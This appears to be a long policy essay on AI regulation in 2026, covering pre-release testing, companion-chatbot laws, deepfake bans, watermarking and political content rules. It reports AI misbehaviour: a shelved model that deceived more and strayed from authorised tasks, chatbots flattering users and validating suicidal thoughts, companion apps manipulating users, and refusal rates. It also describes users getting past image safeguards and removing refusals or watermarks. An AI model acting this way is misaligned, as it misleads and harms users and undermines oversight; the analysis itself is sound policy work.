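A company can also stop its own model. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model deceived more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

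This is evidence in favour of self-regulation. OpenAI found a fault, gave up a launch date despite close commercial competition, and explained why in public. Its tests also covered whether the model deceives its users, which the federal preview might have missed because a benchmark of cyber ability does not measure deception.

But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so the case doesn't show how it would decide if the evidence were less clear or it had more to lose. It gave up little here, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI also made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when Congress was considering several bills and another accident would have been very damaging. And shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where the July attack began.

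In September, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The public learns of a shelved model because the company announces it, but usually learns that managers overrode a warning only after something goes wrong or somebody leaks it. A few visible successes are therefore poor evidence of how often self-regulation fails. A law could help by requiring developers to report confidentially which models they shelved, which they released despite a failed test, and why.

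At the end of September the White House made self-regulation its policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising independent audits, internal controls and a board committee to review them. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The commitment might make breaking a promise more embarrassing, but it gives no official the power to stop a signatory from releasing a model.

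### Objections and replies

The most common objection to testing before release is delay. Speaker Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the industry officials who wanted a 14-day preview raised a narrower version of the same objection. Delaying a valuable model can cost billions of dollars. But the events of June suggest that unplanned intervention is worse for users than a scheduled test. Anthropic's customers had already built Fable 5 into their work when it went offline, whereas people who wait 30 days for a new model can keep using the old one. A law could further limit the cost by setting a firm deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless officials have issued an order.

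Trump adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, large developers want rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. The secrecy of the White House framework gives the charge some support. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

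The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the Act would cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Its verification duties would fall only on developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, which no start-up will have done. Trump has made nearly the opposite argument to Sacks's, writing in September that the regulation that industry leaders want would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't both entrench the leading companies and ruin them. Companies may still ask for rules out of self-interest, but the better test of a clause is who would bear its cost.

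Outside testing also creates more places from which secrets can leak. A rival or a hostile government could use stolen weights or a list of ways to bypass the safeguards. The executive order calls for protection against cyberattacks and dishonest insiders, and the FRONTIER Act lets developers set reasonable security rules for verifiers. Most tests don't require handing over the weights, because testers can send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The testers' findings still need protection, and an agency should hold them only if it can keep them secure.

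A harder problem is that the tests are weak. METR found that even Anthropic's much longer assessment could not confidently rule out misalignment, so a 30-day test won't either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If 50 of every 1,000 new models had a dangerous ability, a test that flagged 70% of these and 10% of the harmless ones would miss 15 dangerous models and flag 95 harmless ones.

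| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Passed | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |

A pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%, but about three in four flagged models are harmless. If officials had to prove that a model was more likely dangerous than not, they could never stop one on this test alone. If every flagged model stayed off the market for good, the public would lose 95 harmless models to avoid 35 dangerous ones. The sensible response to a flag is a short restriction and more testing, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional order roughly fits this approach. Officials should not present a pass as proof of safety, since 15 of the 50 dangerous models would pass.

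The remaining objection is that foreign rivals won't wait. In the same September post, Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had promised to do nothing to hinder AI. That is hard to reconcile with China's registration rules, although those rules mostly concern political content and don't show that China would delay a model over catastrophic risk.

The strength of this objection depends on what a rule delays. If every American model reaches the public 30 days later while its developer keeps working on the next one, the American lead in public products shrinks by 30 days in total, however many models are released. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would interrupt development itself, so over three generations of models the delay could total 180 to 270 days, less whatever progress the company made while waiting. The leading Chinese models were only months behind in late 2026, so a wait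 like Amodei's depends far more than a release delay does on whether China accepts something similar.

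## Protecting people in conversation with chatbots

A model can harm someone who talks to it every night even if it passes every test of its hacking and weapons skills. American legislators have agreed on this kind of harm more readily than on catastrophic risk. By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on chatbots that converse with the public, and Hawaii's legislature had sent a similar bill to the governor, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). Most of the laws give extra protection to minors, and many apply only to companion chatbots, which keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with the user.

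### Why long conversations are a separate hazard

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over hundreds of messages. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him, and it replies with sympathy. The model then uses that reply as part of the input for its next one, so the conversation can drift toward treating the plot as real while the man grows more certain of it. Researchers from three British universities call this an "echo chamber of one". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill, quotes their work.

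Flattery strengthens the effect. People tend to rate agreeable answers more highly, and their ratings shape post-training. A study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, cited in the committee's analysis, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they had been right. Users also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again, so a company that competes for users' time has a reason to keep the flattery.

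Some companies also exploit users' attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

The worst cases involve a person in crisis. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

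### Evidence on loneliness and distress

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else causes both.

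About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. However, use at the first survey was linked to later well-being only indirectly, through use at the second survey. Because the researchers measured that later use and well-being at the same time, people who became unhappy during the year may have turned to the chatbot because of it. The loss of 63% of the original participants adds to the uncertainty.

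An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce it. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also met more people in person, but the researchers found no significant change in emotional state or general well-being.

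The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness. But the result is fairly good evidence that using AI makes some people slightly lonelier. Most participants were not looking for company. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help when they didn't have AI. A law limited to companionship apps would therefore not address this effect.

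Not all the evidence on companion apps is bad. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a 21-day trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, based on OpenAI's data. That is roughly 0.07% of the approximately 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Any population of that size includes many people with these illnesses, and the figure doesn't establish that ChatGPT made anyone ill. But a safeguard that fails for 1% of these users would fail for about 5,600 people a week.

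### The state laws

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to the operator, the company that makes a companion chatbot available to users, even if another company developed the model. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service.

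SB 243 gives operators additional duties toward users they know are minors. Operators must tell these users that they are talking to AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind them of this and suggest a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The 2026 laws are similar in structure but differ in scope. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, according to Eichen and Leong, while other states focus on chatbots that can sustain a relationship. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that most of the laws exempt customer service tools, which would usually include the furniture shop's assistant. ChatGPT can fall within California's definition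 because it can meet a user's social needs and remember earlier conversations.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group with its own model bill, tracks legislation in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. It rates most of the laws enacted by June as protecting minors only from "extreme harms". It rates Washington's higher because that law also covers manipulative features.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

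Suppose a 16-year-old chats without a break for exactly four hours, and the operator knows the user's age. The table shows the number of reminders after the opening notice.

| Rule for a 16-year-old | States | Reminders in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every three hours | California (SB 243), Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island | One, after the third hour |
| Every hour | Connecticut, Washington | Three, with a fourth due as the chat ends |

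Under either rule, breaks could reduce the number of reminders. If an operator restarts the clock after each break, a teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes, stops for dinner and then chats for another hour might see no reminder under a three-hour rule.

Telling users at the start that they are talking to an AI takes almost no effort and prevents real deception. The case for repeating the notice is weaker because it depends on users forgetting. Research quoted in the California committee's analysis suggests that users are often fully aware that a companion chatbot is not a person and find the relationship meaningful anyway, so a reminder tells these users nothing new. A suggestion to take a break might still help by interrupting the conversation.

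Legislators could learn how the interval between reminders affects how long people stay by having operators assign intervals at random. State laws will soon allow a rougher test. Washington's law requires hourly reminders for minors, while neighbouring Oregon's requires them every three hours. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for both. If operators shared their usage data, researchers could compare teenagers on either side of the border, although the two laws differ in other ways too.

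### Responding to talk of suicide

According to MultiState, all of these state laws require a protocol for responding when users talk about suicide or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to others, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. From July 2027, California will require operators to report annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention, which should produce some of the first public data on how often these protocols are used.

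The right response depends on how often detection is wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million teenage users are in imminent danger in a given week. A detector identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 900 teenagers in danger and 9,990 who are not. Only about 8% of the flags are correct. Showing a helpline number to all 10,890 does little harm and could save lives. Telling all their parents would expose thousands of private conversations, and some teenagers would stop confiding in anyone.

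California's newer law, SB 1119, partly reflects this difference. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, describes a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is more flexible. If an operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. If the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

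Threats to other people raise the harder question of when to call the police. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old Canadian's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the police in Canada. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account. A referral to a crisis service would not have warned the people she might attack. But a duty to report every violent message would overwhelm the police with fiction, jokes and angry remarks, so any reporting duty would need a high threshold and a human reviewer.

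### California's stricter proposals

In 2025 California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, but in January 2026 the two organisations dropped their competing ballot measures and backed a joint one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. They paused that campaign after critics argued the legislature should handle the issue. Two bills built on their proposal.

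One of them became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Padilla's office, and Newsom signed it on September 10. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before launching or substantially changing a companion chatbot. The operator must also, by default, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings.

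When the user is a child, the operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, asking for money to maintain the relationship or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. These measures must also cover flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", which an auditor would find much harder to judge than a claim to have feelings.

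The time limit would end the four-hour conversation after one hour unless a parent had changed the setting. It also fits the experimental evidence better than a reminder does, since Zhao and colleagues found that participants saw other people more when they stopped using AI. But the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and two with another's.

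Legislators weakened several parts of the proposal. In April the parallel bill, AB 2023, called for annual audits and required operators to alert a linked parent within 24 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm. SB 1119 requires audits only every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots, and exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Gizmodo cites a Politico report that a late amendment narrowed the cases in which families can sue.

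The final text also deletes SB 243's specific duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and gives no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacement duties start on July 1. Unless another provision fills the gap, the state will apparently have weaker rules for minors in the first half of 2027 than it had in 2026.

O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory can help a chatbot recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. This is reasonable, because a chatbot that forgets last night's conversation can't detect that a teenager has become more desperate. But memory can also deepen attachment and lead the chatbot to raise a dangerous subject again. The bill, SB 1119, compromises by letting users aged 16 and over return to stored conversations,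 provided that the operator does not use these to build a lasting profile. It allows fuller memory for these users only with controls that keep it from weakening the safeguards.

### The GUARD Act

The main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, goes further than California's law. It would ban AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions with minors. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

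At the end of August, after the committee approval, O'Leary still referred to "the absence of federal action". Senators had introduced other bills on chatbots and children. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, that conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

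A ban is easier to explain than California's list of forbidden behaviours, and Character.AI has already barred users under 18 voluntarily. But a general-purpose chatbot may comfort a grieving teenager during a homework session. If a court treated that as a simulated emotional interaction, the safest course for a company would be to exclude minors from the whole service. The evidence on loneliness does not justify such a broad restriction, because the measured effects are small and mostly come from studies of other age groups and uses. The risk of rare but severe harm is a stronger reason for a ban, but better crisis safeguards could reduce that risk while still letting teenagers use the rest of the service.

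### China's rules for human-like services

In China, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies introduced a similar ban through rules rather than legislation, publishing them on April 10, 2026, with effect from July 15. They cover AI services that simulate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Operators must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users.

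State broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that China bars companies from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that companies also may not generate content that could trigger extreme emotional reactions in minors or encourage unsafe behaviour.

An article in Just Security argues that the United States should learn from this and treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. The experiment on giving up AI offers some support, because it found an effect without selecting for teenagers or companion apps. But adults can reasonably choose a companion that others think is bad for them. Safeguards against deception and manipulative farewells would protect adults without taking that choice away.

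China's rules also require user identification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026). Identification makes a ban for minors easier to enforce. It also links a person's name to conversations they might not have with anyone else, which is a serious danger where the state punishes political speech.

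### Finding out who is a minor

Operators can ask users their age, rely on age information from a phone or app store, estimate age from behaviour or a face, or check an identity document. A child can easily lie when asked. Information from a phone is more private than a passport scan, but it can be wrong if a child uses a parent's device. Estimation requires no document but makes mistakes. A document check is more accurate, but it creates records that thieves could steal.

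SB 1119 requires an operator either to determine users' ages, starting with the age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Even under the second option, the operator can't lift the time limits and other default settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult, so an adult who wanted a third hour of conversation would still have to prove their age.

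OpenAI estimates users' ages and moves likely minors into ChatGPT for Teens, but O'Leary's announcement includes no error rate. The rate matters because, for example, if a service with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults mistook 10% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors, it would misclassify 10,000 minors and 45,000 adults.

| | Adult version | Teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
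| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |

A third of the people in the teen version are adults, and 10,000 minors have no special protection. A system that classified more users as minors would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. Misclassified adults can correct the error by showing identification, so even a system that doesn't require documents at first ends up collecting many of them. A law that requires age estimation should also require operators to publish the error rates for adults and for minors, and to delete identity documents once they have confirmed a user's age.

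Age checks also affect adults' right to speak and read anonymously. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Most chatbot conversations are lawful for users of any age, so an age check for the whole service would be harder to defend in court than one for sexual role-play.

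### Teenagers with nobody else to ask

The Gallup survey found that young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it studied were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for such an adult, but a ban does not give these young people a better one. A teenager who is afraid to tell anyone about abuse at home might first describe it to a chatbot, which could explain where to get help.

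In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans, partly because they cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and narrower safeguards. Parental controls work well in families where someone uses them, but they help least the teenagers who most need another source of help, because their parents may be absent or may be the problem.

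SB 1119 has the same weakness. If no parent links an account, the default limits stay in place until the teenager turns 18, although two hours a day is enough time to ask for help. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance could do more damage if cautious companies make their chatbots avoid every upset teenager, though the law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Regulators should therefore test whether a chatbot gives a frightened child a useful answer and directs them to a person who can help, as well as whether it avoids the forbidden replies.

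## Banned, labelled and politically controlled content

Legislators ban a small part of what models produce, such as sexual images of real people who did not consent, and require labels on much more of it. Laws on companion chatbots protect the user, but bans on fake nudes protect the people depicted, who often have never used the model. Some governments also try to steer models' politics, and copyright law limits what models may be trained on and reproduce.

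### Sexual images without consent

Apps that undress people in photographs had circulated for years before users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to do the same in January 2026. Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). X announced restrictions, but BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that these did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that 57 members of the European Parliament called in mid-January for a ban on such apps under the AI Act.

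The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act contained no such ban. The Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. A "nudify" app breaks the law because of its purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot that edits photographs does so only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and its developer lacks reasonable safeguards.

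Those safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, and the developer must correct misuse that it sees or that people report. Köver notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's existing blocks, so regulators will soon have to decide how many failures a reasonable safeguard may have. Companies must already meet the standard, but the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for it until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

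The ban does not cover cartoons, images made with consent, or edits that expose nothing more, such as a new background. It has no exception for realistic satirical images. This seems a small loss, since a satirist can still mock a politician with an obvious caricature.

The AI Act leaves a larger gap for private users, because its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image has therefore probably not broken the Act. That case is left to criminal law, and a 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such images when this is likely to cause serious harm.

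Open-weight image models are the hardest case. Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, had warned that making the original developer liable for every misuse would cripple open research. Much depends on what counts as "significant technical modification". Developers of open image models can hardly comply if regulators decide that the cheap retraining used to remove refusals doesn't qualify. If it does, authorities have to pursue the individuals who did the retraining, who are often anonymous.

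A developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse material may commit a crime by producing it. The regulation allows such tests where national law provides a defence for them. In countries without such a defence, developers could be unable to test the safeguard the EU requires.

The United States regulates publication rather than the tool. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps a victim who has found the image, but at Grok's January rate, its users would have made more than 320,000 other images in that time. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that 48 hours is too short to check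 a complaint and that the removal rules do little to deter false ones, so platforms will delete lawful material to be safe. The EU's approach avoids this problem because it does not depend on complaints about single images.

### How labels and watermarks work

Most AI-made content is legal, and the usual rule is that people should be able to tell that AI made it. People can read a visible label, such as an icon in the corner of a picture, without any equipment, but anyone can crop it out. Metadata is a record attached to the file, naming the tool that made it. A digital signature shows whether someone has altered the record, but a screenshot doesn't copy the record at all. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels, and can survive some copying and editing. Google uses both its SynthID watermark and C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, according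 to Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels to adjust and loses its metadata when someone copies it. In a common design, before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. To detect the watermark, anyone with the key can reconstruct the halves and count the green tokens.

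Suppose this raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 65%. A text of 200 tokens then contains about 130 green ones, when unmarked text would average 100 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The result is

(130 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. With 40 tokens, the marked text has about 26 green ones against an average of 20, and about one unmarked text in 25 would do as well by chance. A teacher who relied on 40 tokens would accuse many innocent students.

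Code is harder to mark because the programming language often dictates the next token. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Calmon, 2025) describes the choices in coding as "near-deterministic". If only one token in five leaves the model a real choice, the 200-token example contains about 106 green tokens, and more than a fifth of unmarked programs would contain at least as many. Such a program would need about 5,000 tokens to give the same confidence as 200 tokens of prose.

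A developer can push the model harder towards green tokens, but this makes the code worse. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) tested several watermarks on the model DeepSeek-Coder, at strengths that preserved 80% of its unmarked performance. Detection scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Settings that improved the code made detection sharply worse. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can remove much of the mark by deleting the comments, which doesn't affect what the program does. Its method puts the mark only where the code could be written in more than one way, which improved detection on a standard set of programming problems.

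Watermarks are also hard to detect in short passages of ordinary prose. Papercheck (2026), a company with a commercial interest in other kinds of checks, cites tests in which three watermarking schemes missed 70%, 80% and 83% of short marked passages, even though nobody had tried to remove the marks. It also reported in August that nobody outside the AI companies could yet check a document for a watermark.

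Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes two alternatives. A developer can store everything its model produces and let people search the collection, which creates a privacy problem. Alternatively, a separate program can look for patterns typical of machine-written text. In a 2023 test, seven such programs wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Those programs are old, but the error is serious because a person with a limited vocabulary can write as predictably as a model.

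No method shows that unmarked content is genuine. A fraudster can use an open-weight model without a watermark, so labelling honest content well might make an unlabelled fake more convincing.

### Labelling rules in the EU, China and California

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company that supplies a generative system to put a machine-readable mark on its output. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. The article also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-written article if a competent editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it, but a spell-check or a quick approval is not enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026).

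The voluntary code of practice for Article 50 sets technical requirements for meeting these duties. Signatories must mark images, audio and video in at least two ways, such as with signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only one kind of mark, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. Signatories must also offer a detector, normally for free, and make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, so that a journalist doesn't have to try each company's separately.

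The Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking because it is a technical output that does not mislead readers. The law firm William Fry thinks the exemption probably covers comments inside the code but not a separate explanation of it. A coding assistant may therefore have to mark its explanation but not the program. The exemption is sensible because code watermarks perform badly, but it means the rules do not help trace malicious software to the model that wrote it.

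By November 18 the code had 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, is not on the list but must still obey Article 50. Meta's signature is more surprising, since it refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says the company has worked on labelling AI content since February 2024, so this code probably requires less change.

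China's labelling rules are broader than the EU's, while California's cover less.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026, but December 2 for marks on existing systems | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Images, audio, video and text | A record in the file's metadata | Images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | Content that could mislead the public, including text | Users must have the option to add one |
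| Duties of online platforms | None specific to hosting | Look for marks and label suspected AI content | Large platforms must show the hidden data from 2027 |

California's law applies to developers with more than a million monthly users, who must also offer a free detector. It does not cover text, where the technology is weakest. China requires platforms to check files for hidden marks and tell users what they find. This helps people scrolling through a feed, who can't read the marks themselves. But platforms must also guess about unmarked files, and a wrong guess can put an AI label on a real photograph.

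### China's political requirements

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Models may not produce content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system, harms national security or undermines social stability. The same article prohibits discrimination, violence, obscenity and false information, so it lists ordinary safety rules and political censorship together. The measures exempt tools that a company or laboratory uses only internally. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register before launch.

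A technical standard first issued in 2024 sets out the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. Limiting both missed harms and wrongful refusals is better engineering than most Western proposals for filters, which penalise only missed harms. But the limit on refusals does not protect a citizen whose question is on the forbidden list, and vague prohibitions give developers good reason to make that list long.

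The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. In September 2025, a US Commerce Department centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a rival government, but its finding is consistent with what Chinese rules require.

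These controls weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. People in China who depend on registered services cannot choose a version like this.

### The American neutrality order

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes prioritizing accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke these terms, the company may have to pay for the model's removal. Guidance from December 2025 lets companies show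 compliance largely through documents such as model descriptions and usage policies, without revealing the model's weights.

Some evidence supports the complaint behind the order. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But perception is an imperfect measure of bias, because a correct answer about vaccines or crime rates can favour one party.

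Anthropic tried a different method in November 2025. It gave models paired requests from opposing political sides, such as two essays on the same policy, and checked whether they put equal effort into both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Claude did the grading, which is a reason for caution, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The method is still more useful for a buyer than asking people whether an answer feels slanted, because it compares how a model treats the two sides.

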